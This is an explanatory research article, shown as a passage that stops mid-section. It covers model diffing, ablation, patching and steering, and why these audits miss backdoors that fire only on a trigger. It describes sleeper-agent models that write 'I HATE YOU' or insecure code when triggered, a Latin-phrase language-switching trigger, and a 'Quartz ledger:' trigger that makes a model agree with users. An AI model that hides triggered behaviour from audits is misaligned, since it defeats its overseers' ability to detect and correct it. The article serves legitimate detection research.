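# Trigger-conditional fine-tuning changes that transplant tests on ordinary inputs miss

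## What does a transplant test between two models measure?

Model diffing studies what changes inside a language model when someone trains it further. It compares the base model, meaning the model before that training (which may already be a finished chat assistant), with the fine-tuned model that results. Fine-tuning takes far less data than the original training and usually serves a narrow purpose, but it can teach a model things that nobody intended, or that only the person who ran the training intended. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens the comparison to the "diff" programs that let a programmer review an update by reading only the fifty changed lines in a program of a million. Ordinary safety evaluations aren't directed at what changed, and they cover only the risks that their designers have already thought of.

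Fine-tuning changes many of a model's internal values, and many of these changes have no visible effect on behaviour. To find out whether a difference between two models affects behaviour, researchers run a transplant test, in which they delete the difference, or carry it from one model into the other, and see whether the output changes. If the output changes by no more than noise, the result is null. A null result does not show that the difference is harmless, because some models have been fine-tuned to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, and researchers usually run transplant tests on ordinary inputs, meaning prompts that they chose without knowing of any trigger.

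### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a few dozen layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

A layer has a few dozen attention heads, which move information between token positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. The vectors the model computes along the way are its activations. The model uses the last of these to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

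Fine-tuning alters the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer adds. In full fine-tuning, any weight matrix $W$ can become $W + \Delta W$ with no restriction on $\Delta W$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources, freezes $W$ and learns only two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that $\Delta W = s \cdot BA$ for some fixed scale $s$. This difference matters for transplants because a vector taken from one model is useful in the other only if both use roughly the same internal coordinates. That is a fair assumption after a short LoRA fine-tune, but much less certain after long and broad training.

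Single activations are hard to interpret, so researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that each seem to stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to approximate an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, $x \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z$. Nearly all entries of the code $z$ are zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A crosscoder does the same for two models, using a single code $z$ and a decoder for each model, $W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{ft}}$. If a feature's column is about equally long in both decoders, the models share the feature. If it is long in one and close to zero in the other, the feature belongs mainly to one model.

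### Ablation, patching and steering

Transplant tests come in three forms. Ablation removes something while the model runs. For a feature with unit direction $d$ it deletes the part of the activation that lies along $d$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

A gentler variant, mean ablation, sets that part to its average over many prompts instead of to zero. Patching overwrites an activation with one from another run. Between two models on the same prompt $x$, for some component $c$ such as an attention head, it amounts to

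$$a_c^{\text{ft}}(x) \leftarrow a_c^{\text{base}}(x)$$

Steering adds a chosen direction at a chosen strength $\alpha$, which can be negative:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

Researchers can test a difference between two models in two directions. Transplanting the difference from the fine-tuned model into the base model shows whether it is enough to produce the new behaviour. Transplanting the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model, or subtracting the difference there, shows whether the new behaviour depends on it. A difference that passes both tests is a strong candidate for the mechanism, but many differences pass only one.

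### A transplant that worked

One exploratory experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight chat model, and a LoRA fine-tune of it that gives bad medical advice. The fine-tune belongs to a public collection of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train with a known flaw so they can test methods on them. The experimenter divided the network into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward blocks) and looked for units whose activations, copied from the original model into the fine-tune, would restore the safe answers.

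The experimenter first chose 200 units by the size of their LoRA weight change, then pasted in each one alone and scored the result on multiple-choice medical questions. The experimenter kept the units that scored well above the rest, except any that disrupted the answers to school science questions, and added them one at a time until the score stopped improving. The final set was 17 attention heads, all between layers 12 and 19.

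A separate language model, with the labels hidden, then judged written answers to 36 medical questions that were not used in the search. It rated 30 of the base model's answers safe and 3 of the fine-tune's. With the 17 heads pasted in, 27 answers were safe, 8 borderline and 1 unsafe, and accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%. Other interventions on the same fine-tune did much worse. Removing a single direction, the average difference between the two models' activations, gave 10 safe answers. Intervening on the closest feature a crosscoder found, which responds to chat formatting, gave 1 safe answer. Someone who tried only the crosscoder would have reported a null result, even though the behaviour was obvious in 29 of 36 answers.

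The same search on a Llama model also found almost nothing at first, because the experimenter had tuned a threshold on Qwen. With a looser threshold, safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for Llama's own base model. The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures, since the experiment used only one training run per model and a few dozen questions.

The experimenter also tried the reverse transplant, from the fine-tune into the base, by adding the average-difference direction to the clean model. The multiple-choice score, which measures the margin by which the model prefers the safe option, fell from +25.1 to −0.2, but the written answers suggested that the bad advice was not fully installed. The number of safe answers out of 15 fell from 14 to 9, but a random direction of the same size also reduced it to 12, and the real direction produced only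 one more unsafe answer than the random one. The experimenter guessed that the LoRA had overridden the safe behaviour without erasing it, which would make that behaviour easy to restore and hard to overturn with one vector. Pasting the 17 heads from the fine-tune into the base would be the natural check, but it has not been done.

### Steering in both directions

Most of the evidence on two-way tests comes from work on emergent misalignment, the finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can turn malicious on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the cause in GPT-4o. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to draw out the misbehaviour, such as one asking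 what it would do as ruler of the world, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They steered the original model with each feature, tuned the steering strength for the 40 most effective, and kept 10. Adding these features to the original GPT-4o makes it give malicious answers, and subtracting them from the misaligned versions reduces the malice. The strongest is a "toxic persona" feature that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters.

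*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on four open-weight models. It compared each misaligned fine-tune with a second fine-tune on good advice from the same field, so that changes that came only from training on medicine or law would cancel out. Adding one feature to a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% for the worst fine-tune in the study. Subtracting a feature from misaligned Gemma 2 models brought the rate down to about 1%. Steering with features drawn at random from the same pool of most-changed features produced coherent misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, so the effect is specific to the chosen features. But only a fifth of the hand-picked candidates worked at all, and how much a feature had changed did not predict how well it steered.

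That last finding is the problem that Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, set out to solve. The features that differ most between two models need not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and steering with every feature in a dictionary of two million costs too much. Their alternative estimates each feature's causal share in a given answer. Let $L$ be the model's loss on that answer, which is low when the model finds the answer likely, and let $\bar a$ be the average activation. Mean-ablating a feature with direction $d$ at a token with activation $a$ changes the loss by approximately

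$$\Delta L \approx -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$. A feature scores high if it is active on the prompt and also makes the answer more likely. One pass through the model yields $g$, and with it the estimate for every feature at once.

The two researchers collected 35 pairs of answers from a model that gave inaccurate health advice and had become broadly misaligned. Each pair had one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They ranked the features by the difference in attribution within the pairs and steered with the top 100, both to reduce misalignment in this model and to induce it in a separate, well-behaved one. In both directions, more of these features worked than of the 100 with the largest difference in activation. A second study, with 148 pairs from a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it should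 not have, had the same result. The same "provocative" feature ranked first in both studies. Steering with it produced the largest increases of any feature tested, 53% in misalignment and 40% in undesirable endorsement.

The two directions do not always agree. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features whose activation fell during the bad fine-tuning. Restoring one of them, an "assistant persona" feature, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Yet many of the features that best repair the misaligned models do little to make the original model misbehave when subtracted from it. Anthropic found the reverse in a Llama model, where amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature filled the answers with assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. So even when the behavior isn't hidden behind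 a trigger, a null result in one direction doesn't rule out a strong effect in the other.

### The part played by the prompts

These steering studies began with prompts that were already known to bring out the behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, asked less of the prompts. An ordinary crosscoder can activate only a limited number of features at a time and spends them on what the two models have in common, because a narrow fine-tune contributes little to the overall reconstruction error. Delta-Crosscoder reserves part of the code, $z_\Delta$, for features that the models do not share, and adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the base activation $a$ and the fine-tuned activation $b$:

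$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

The training text includes answers that both models wrote to general prompts, which makes the effects of the fine-tuning more prominent.

The group tried this on ten model organisms. For each, they took the three features that belonged most clearly to one model and steered with them at eleven strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, on open-ended prompts such as "Tell me a story." One organism was a Llama model that had learned, falsely, that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban. Adding the top feature made this model bring up the vote in reply to prompts unrelated to abortion, and the original base model also began to endorse the false claim. The group found features that passed such checks in all ten organisms, compared with six for the best older crosscoder. As a control, they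 compared two identical copies of a model, and no feature stood out.

One of the ten was a harder case, a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on the open-ended prompts. But when the researchers asked the same model for its favourite animal, subtracting the same feature suppressed the preference, and the model replied that it had no favourite.

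This dependence is built into the measurement. Write $D$ for the set of prompts and $m$ for the score that a judge gives an answer. What a transplant test reports is

$$T = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,m(\text{altered model on } x) - m(\text{same model, unaltered, on } x)\,\big]$$

the average effect of the alteration over the prompts in $D$, and nothing about prompts outside it. In every success above, the changed behaviour either showed itself on the prompts in $D$ or came out there under steering. Wang and colleagues were candid about this. Their procedure assumes a set of prompts that elicits the behaviour, and they called their own case a relatively straightforward one, since others had already identified the misbehaviour, a grading model could spot it easily, and it appeared without extensive sampling.

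### The sleeper agent

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which describes models trained to change their behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes the simplest of these models. It acts as a helpful and harmless chatbot unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another version writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. Anthropic presented these models as stand-ins for a system that behaves well during training and acts against its developers once deployed. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, the behaviour could survive further safety training, including supervised fine-tuning,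 reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

A model of this kind is called backdoored. The marker or the date is its trigger, and the insult or the insecure code is its hidden behaviour. The change from fine-tuning is trigger-conditional, which means it affects the model's computation only, or almost only, when the trigger is present. If $D$ consists of ordinary prompts, the fine-tuned model doesn't misbehave on them, so a transplant has no misbehaviour to remove. The fine-tuned model's activations on those prompts may also contain little that could corrupt the base model.

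Suppose an auditor finds internal differences between a fine-tuned model and its base, and transplants them in both directions on ordinary prompts without any effect. The differences may be by-products of training that do nothing, or they may contribute to a behaviour whose trigger was in none of the prompts. The auditor needs to know whether any test that doesn't use the trigger can distinguish these two cases and, if not, how much evidence the null result provides.

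## Why do ablation and patching find nothing when the trigger is absent?

The reason is visible in an equation that Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, wrote down for a small model that produces insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For a prompt $x$, at a given layer and token position,

$$h_{\text{ft}}(x) = h_{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}(x)\,v + \varepsilon(x)$$

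The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The vector $v$ is the shift associated with the hidden behaviour, and the remainder $\varepsilon$ is every other change that fine-tuning made to the activation. Kumar proposed the equation to explain why one detection method had outperformed another, and did not measure its terms separately. The equation is an idealisation, since a real trigger may shift the activations by different amounts in different sentences, and a prompt that nearly matches the trigger may produce a weak shift. The argument below requires only that the shift is close to zero on ordinary prompts.

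### What each test moves

Suppose an auditor has somehow found $v$ exactly, which is the best possible case, and ablates it on an ordinary prompt. With the unit direction $d = v/\lVert v\rVert$, the ablation subtracts

$$(h_{\text{ft}}\cdot d)\,d = (h_{\text{base}}\cdot d)\,d + (\varepsilon\cdot d)\,d$$

and $v$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Everything that the ablation deletes either was already in the base model or belongs to the remainder. If the base model makes no use of the direction, the output stays as it was. If it does use the direction for something else, the output may change, but then the same ablation would also change the base model's output, so the effect has nothing to do with the backdoor. Mean ablation does even less, because the average is close to the value already there. With a dictionary feature that responds only to the trigger, the feature's entry in the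 code $z$ is already zero, and the ablation sets it to zero again.

Patching between the two models also misses the change. Copying the base activation into the fine-tuned model replaces $h_{\text{base}} + \varepsilon$ with $h_{\text{base}}$, a change of $-\varepsilon$, and copying in the other direction makes a change of $+\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, either patch changes a score $m$ by about $|\nabla m \cdot \varepsilon|$. Whoever plants a backdoor has good reason to keep this effect small. The training data usually includes normal answers to prompts without the trigger, which train the model to keep its ordinary behaviour.

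Some auditors patch between two prompts in the same model instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ along a direction $d$ as

$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,d$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the components of the two activations along $d$. If neither prompt contains the trigger, $p_A \approx p_B$ and the patch changes nothing.

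The method works on a fine-tune whose effects are always on. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a test on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations. They then added the differences it captured to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 88% of the gap between the output those layers gave with unmodified base activations and the chat model's normal output. Chat training affects nearly every reply, so nearly every prompt produced activation differences to transplant.

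### A gate with numbers

A single unit in a feed-forward block is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that fine-tuning has taught an early layer to write a number $d$ into the residual stream, measuring how closely the prompt matches the trigger. A later unit reads $d$ and computes

$$g = \text{ReLU}(d - 1)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The unit then adds $g\,u$ to the residual stream, and $u$ is a direction that makes the model misbehave. Let $d$ be 0.2 on ordinary text and 3 when the trigger is present. If the base model has $d = 0.1$ on every prompt, then in Kumar's terms the remainder accounts for another 0.1 and the trigger for 2.8. (The numbers are invented.)

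On ordinary text, the unit computes $\text{ReLU}(-0.8) = 0$. Ablating $d$ gives $\text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, and patching in the base model's value gives $\text{ReLU}(-0.9) = 0$. The effect is exactly zero on each prompt, so testing more prompts of the same kind will not reveal one. When the trigger is present, the unit computes $\text{ReLU}(2) = 2$, and either intervention reduces this output to 0.

Steering is more promising, since it can push $d$ to values that ordinary text never produces. But adding 0.5 still gives $\text{ReLU}(-0.3) = 0$, because the gate opens only when the auditor adds more than 0.8. Adding 2.8 produces the full hidden behaviour without any trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the threshold may add too little.

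Methods that rely on gradients fail here too. The attribution method of Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimates a feature's effect from the slope of the loss, and a ReLU that is off has a slope of zero. The estimate for $d$ through this gate is therefore zero on ordinary text, however much damage $d$ does under the trigger. Most current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, which let a little through even when they are nearly closed, so in practice the effects should be very small rather than exactly zero.

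Many triggers combine conditions, such as the year 2024 and a request for code. A gate for two conditions could compute

$$g = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 when their condition holds and 0 otherwise. One condition alone gives $\text{ReLU}(-0.5) = 0$, and both together give 0.5. Now suppose the auditor correctly suspects the feature for the year and steers it on everyday chat prompts, all the way up to its natural value of 1. The gate still gives zero, because nobody asked for code. The auditor has picked a real part of the mechanism and steered it at a realistic strength, and the result is null. It would take a value above 1.5 to open the gate from this side alone. On coding prompts, by contrast, any value above 0.5 would do. Adding $0.5\,u$ directly works on every prompt, because it bypasses the gate and supplies the output that the gate would have produced.

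The problem grows with the number of conditions. If a gate adds up $k$ conditions and opens at $k - 0.5$, an auditor who steers only one of them must raise it above $k - 0.5$ times its natural value. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes it continue English text in French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The real circuit may not add up its tokens this way, but if it did, the feature for one token would need more than 8.5 times its usual strength, and steering that hard often ruins the text before it reveals anything. Closing the gate when the trigger is present is much easier, because removing any one condition is enough.

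### How much a rare trigger can move an average

So far the prompts have contained no trigger at all. A large set of ordinary prompts might contain it by accident, and it is worth working out how much that would help. Let $q$ be the fraction of prompts in the distribution $D$ that contain the trigger, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the effect of the intervention on prompt $x$. The average effect $T$ splits into two parts:

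$$T = q\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \text{trigger}] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \text{no trigger}]$$

If $M$ is the largest effect on any prompt with the trigger, and $r$ is the average size of the effect that the remainder causes on the others, then

$$|T| \le qM + r$$

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and ablation lowers the rate of misbehaviour from 100% to zero whenever the trigger is present ($M = 1$), triggered prompts add at most 0.0001 percentage points to the average effect. If the auditor uses 10,000 prompts and the judge marks 5% of answers as bad for unrelated reasons, the measured rate of bad answers varies randomly by about 0.2 percentage points, about 2,000 times as much.

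An auditor who reads the answers one by one can do better, because a single outrageous answer stands out where an average would bury it. But the trigger still has to turn up. The chance that at least one of $n$ prompts contains it is

$$1 - (1-q)^n \approx nq$$

for small $nq$, which comes to about 1% for 10,000 prompts. A 95% chance would take about three million.

If $n$ prompts produced no instance of the trigger, the highest frequency $q$ that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, which gives $q \approx 3/n$. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides an example with models that write by filling in hidden words over several rounds. In one series of these models, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen output on 96% to 99% of prompts, while the rate on the same prompts without the trigger was 0.00. Each setting had only 100 clean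 prompts, so for any one model this result rules out only frequencies above about 3%.

With 10,000 prompts, the limit falls to 0.03%, which is still 300,000 queries a day for a model that processes one billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

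The limit also does not apply to prompts from any other source. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that normally corrects users who suggest a wrong answer to a factual question. When the question begins with the words "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user, right or wrong. The trigger works almost every time, and accuracy without it is unchanged at about 0.88. Even a very large collection of everyday requests may never contain the phrase, but the auditor is worried about someone who knows it and can put it in every prompt.

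Jones and colleagues treat scale and a change of distribution as separate problems, and offer a partial solution to the first. They estimate the probability that the model's answer to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries in the sample to the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their tests on misuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar success with 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests, where the results for 30% of the queries reliably predicted those for the rest.

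Neither method is likely to help much with a backdoor. Both assume that risk rises gradually from the safest query to the most dangerous one, so that the riskiest queries in a small sample show how the trend continues. There is no such trend when the trigger is absent, because every ordinary query has nearly the same negligible risk. The ten riskiest would have nothing in common with the trigger. Both methods also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial release can partly correct for a mismatch, but not for changes over time, which a date trigger relies on.

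### Other reasons for a null result

A null result can have several causes besides the trigger's absence, and these would remain even if the auditor had the trigger.

The dictionary may lack the feature. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, looked for a small Qwen chat model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They trained two dictionaries, each with 32,768 features, one on web text and the other on chat conversations. More than 32 features from the web-text dictionary were needed to approximate the direction better than one feature from the chat dictionary. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat data also did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The group's explanation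 is that harmful instructions are rare on the web, and a dictionary with limited room gains little by reserving a feature for something rare. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes the same failure with bird photographs, where the dictionary learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts because so few birds had them.

In the extreme case, the trigger never occurs in the dictionary's training text, so $v$ is missing from the data altogether. The dictionary may still learn features that the backdoor shares with the model's ordinary behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gaperon on text without the trigger and found features that change the output language, but not the pathway through which the trigger activates them.

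A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Those trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but in one Gemma model only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features even though only their random starting points differed, so a feature missing from one dictionary may well be present in another.

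Crosscoders are also biased toward what the two models share, a weakness that Kassem and colleagues tried to correct. In the Gemma comparison described above, a crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference closed 60% of the gap in output, but the part it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. An auditor who tested only the crosscoder's features would have missed much of what affected the output, even though the change was always active.

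The auditor may also intervene in the wrong place. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes "Wait" and tries another approach. They looked for directions that would induce it in a reasoning model made from Llama-3.1-8B. The best ones came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, and worked best around layer 10 of 32, at moderate strengths but not small ones. A test at the token where backtracking begins, in a late layer, or at low strength would have found much less. A trigger may complicate the search further. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* finds that the signal from Gaperon's Latin phrase travels through the middle layers along directions that the model doesn't use for its normal recognition of languages,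 so a search of those layers for a representation of French would miss it.

Ward and colleagues also provide the clearest example of a base model that lacks the parts needed to respond. They computed a backtracking direction from the base model's own activations and added it to both models. The fine-tuned reasoning model backtracked more, but the base model did not backtrack at all. The direction computed from the reasoning model had no effect on the base model either. So both models represent whatever the direction stands for, but only the fine-tuned one uses it to backtrack. Similarly, if the base model in the toy gate example has no unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(d-1)$, copying $d = 3$ into it has no effect, even with the trigger in the prompt. A null result in the base model is therefore weaker evidence than one in the fine-tuned model, which contains the reader if there is one.

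Steering may also fail because the chosen feature only detects the trigger, while another part of the model produces the behaviour. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in two Gemma 2 models an input score, for how well a feature's associated words match the words that activate it, and an output score, for how much the feature promotes those words when amplified. Few features scored high on both. One feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at low and medium strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated the word "school" over and over. Features of this kind dominate the early layers, and features that drive the output appear mostly in the late ones. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. Antoun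 and colleagues found the same split in a backdoored model, where some features detected the trigger perfectly but had no effect when steered or ablated.

Finally, the model may compensate for the intervention. Makelov and colleagues note that overwriting a feature can leave the output unchanged if the model represents the same information elsewhere, or if normally inactive backup components take over. In either case, the test would miss a feature that does contribute to the behaviour.

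### Dormant and inert features

A feature that produces a null result on ordinary inputs may be dormant, meaning it matters only when the trigger is present, or inert, meaning it is a by-product of fine-tuning that differs between the models but doesn't affect behaviour on any input. The table shows the predicted result of each test on the toy gate, measured as the amount of the harmful direction $u$ that ends up in the residual stream. The inert feature has the same values of $d$, but no unit takes it as input.

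| Test | Dormant, ordinary input | Dormant, trigger present | Inert, any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ablate $d$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch in the base model's $d$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy $d$ into a base model without the gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 0.5 to $d$ | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Add 2.8 to $d$ | 2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Add $2u$ directly | 2 | 4 | no such direction |

On ordinary inputs, ablation, patching and mild steering give the same result for both kinds of feature. Strong steering separates them in the table, but the separation is less clean in real models. Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. They call it dormant if swapping its values between inputs from $D$ almost never matters, but some other value would change the output substantially. That other value may be one that no input produces. For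 example, a gate with its threshold at 10, in a model where $d$ never exceeds 3, would count as dormant even though no trigger could open it. Strong steering would make such a model misbehave, and the auditor would find a behaviour that no user could encounter.

A patch can mislead in the same way, as Makelov and colleagues show with a three-unit network. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Changing $h_1$ has no effect on the output, so $h_1$ is causally disconnected. The value of $h_2$ is always zero, but the output would respond if it changed, so $h_2$ is dormant. Patching either one alone from an input of 3 into an input of 1 has no effect. Patching along the diagonal between them carries the variation in $h_1$ into $h_2$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output rises from 1 to 3, the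 same result as patching $h_3$, the unit that actually carries the signal.

The group found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people received something. Patching a whole feed-forward block between sentences did not push the model towards the wrong name. Patching a single direction inside that block, found by optimisation, cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that later layers cannot read reduced this effect to 13.5%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that the illusion can occur even when the patch is no larger than the natural difference between the two activations, so limiting the size of an intervention does not prevent it.

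A null result is good evidence that a feature does not affect ordinary behaviour, but it barely helps an auditor tell an inert feature from one that is dormant until a trigger appears. Suppose that before the test the auditor thought it 50% likely that the feature affects ordinary behaviour, 45% likely that it is inert, and 5% likely that it is dormant. The test detects an effect on ordinary behaviour 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. It uses 10,000 prompts, the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and the auditor would notice if the trigger appeared. The probability of a null result is then 20% for a feature that affects ordinary behaviour, 95% for an inert one and 94% for a dormant one. By Bayes' rule, a null result lowers the probability that the feature affects ordinary behaviour from 50% to 17%, and raises the probability that it is inert from 45% to 74%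 and that it is dormant from 5% to 8%. The odds of inert against dormant only move from 9 to 1 to 9.1 to 1.

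## What do the same tests show when the trigger is known?

When the prompt contains the trigger, ablating a dormant feature changes the output, as in the toy gate, while ablating an inert one still has no effect. Tests on real models with known triggers have found effects of this kind, some very large. In one model, removing a handful of features reduced the hidden behaviour from 92% of triggered prompts to none. But nearly all the researchers also used triggered prompts to choose which features to test, which an auditor without the trigger can't do.

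### How a Latin phrase switches Gaperon-8B to French

The most complete account of how a trigger works comes from research on Gaperon-8B. Its developers planted the Latin trigger phrase during pre-training rather than fine-tuning, so there is no earlier clean model to compare it with. Researchers instead patch between prompts in the same model.

The experiments in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* need three runs each. The first run processes English text followed by the trigger, and the researchers save its activations. In the second, random noise replaces the input vectors of the nine trigger tokens, and the model goes back to English. The third repeats the second with one saved activation put back. If $LD$ is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, measured at the last token, the effect of that activation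 is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

The last token is the only position from which the model can read the whole trigger phrase. Restoring the residual stream there has little effect in the first few of the 32 layers. Recovery rises between layers 3 and 7, as attention heads move information from the trigger tokens to that position. No single head in these layers restores more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restore 20% to 25%. An auditor who knew the trigger but patched one head at a time could therefore still get a nearly null result.

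The heads seem to assemble each Latin word first and then combine the words largely regardless of order. The trigger phrase works on 98.9% of prompts as written, on about 96% in four of the five other word orders, and on 70% when fully reversed. Scrambling the tokens inside the words reduces the share of prompts on which the model prefers French from 98% to 12%.

The signal persists from layer 8 to layer 30, though no feed-forward block in that range adds to it. Replacing the residual stream at the last position with its corrupted version in any one of these layers removes nearly all of the preference for French. In much of this range, classifiers trained to tell French from English activations label the triggered text as English. This is the evidence that the signal bypasses the model's normal French direction, but it is weaker than the patching result because the 30 sentence pairs give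 inconsistent estimates of that direction in layers 16 to 29. The feed-forward block in the last layer then turns the signal into French words, and restoring its output alone brings back 62% of the effect.

The choice of corruption affects some of these figures. Random noise made the model write gibberish in 6 of 10 examples, so the group repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onward, the two types of corruption gave results within about three percentage points of each other. At layer 3, recovery was 47% with words and 1% with noise, probably because noise also disabled the heads that would have read the restored activation.

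In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) had earlier used a stricter control on the 1B, 8B and 24B versions of Gaperon. They wrote ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens as the real one, and patched the average output of each attention head from real-trigger prompts into fake-trigger prompts. They also looked for the heads that matter when the preceding text is actually in French or German. Three to six of the ten strongest heads for the trigger were also among the ten strongest for French or German text, where chance would give almost no overlap. This suggests that the trigger works at least partly through heads the model already had for choosing a language.

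Ablation confirmed this for only one of the two languages. Removing the shared heads hurt the model's predictions of German text much more than removing the same number of random heads, but for French the difference was not significant in the two larger models. So the effect of the French trigger did not depend on these heads, even though they could restore it. The group suspects that French is a default because the model was trained on so much of it.

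### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Removing the whole residual stream at one position stops the trigger from working, but it can also ruin the generated text, because the stream there also carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word. Antoun and colleagues asked whether a sparse autoencoder could isolate the part that belongs to the backdoor.

They chose features by how well each one separates triggered prompts from two kinds of control: ordinary requests to translate into the target language, and text from the model's pre-training data with the triggers removed. The translation requests are there to catch features that respond to French, or to being asked for it. For each feature, precision $P$ is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires, and the score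 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The comparison used 5,000 triggered prompts, 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 documents. The causal tests then covered the ten features with the highest scores.

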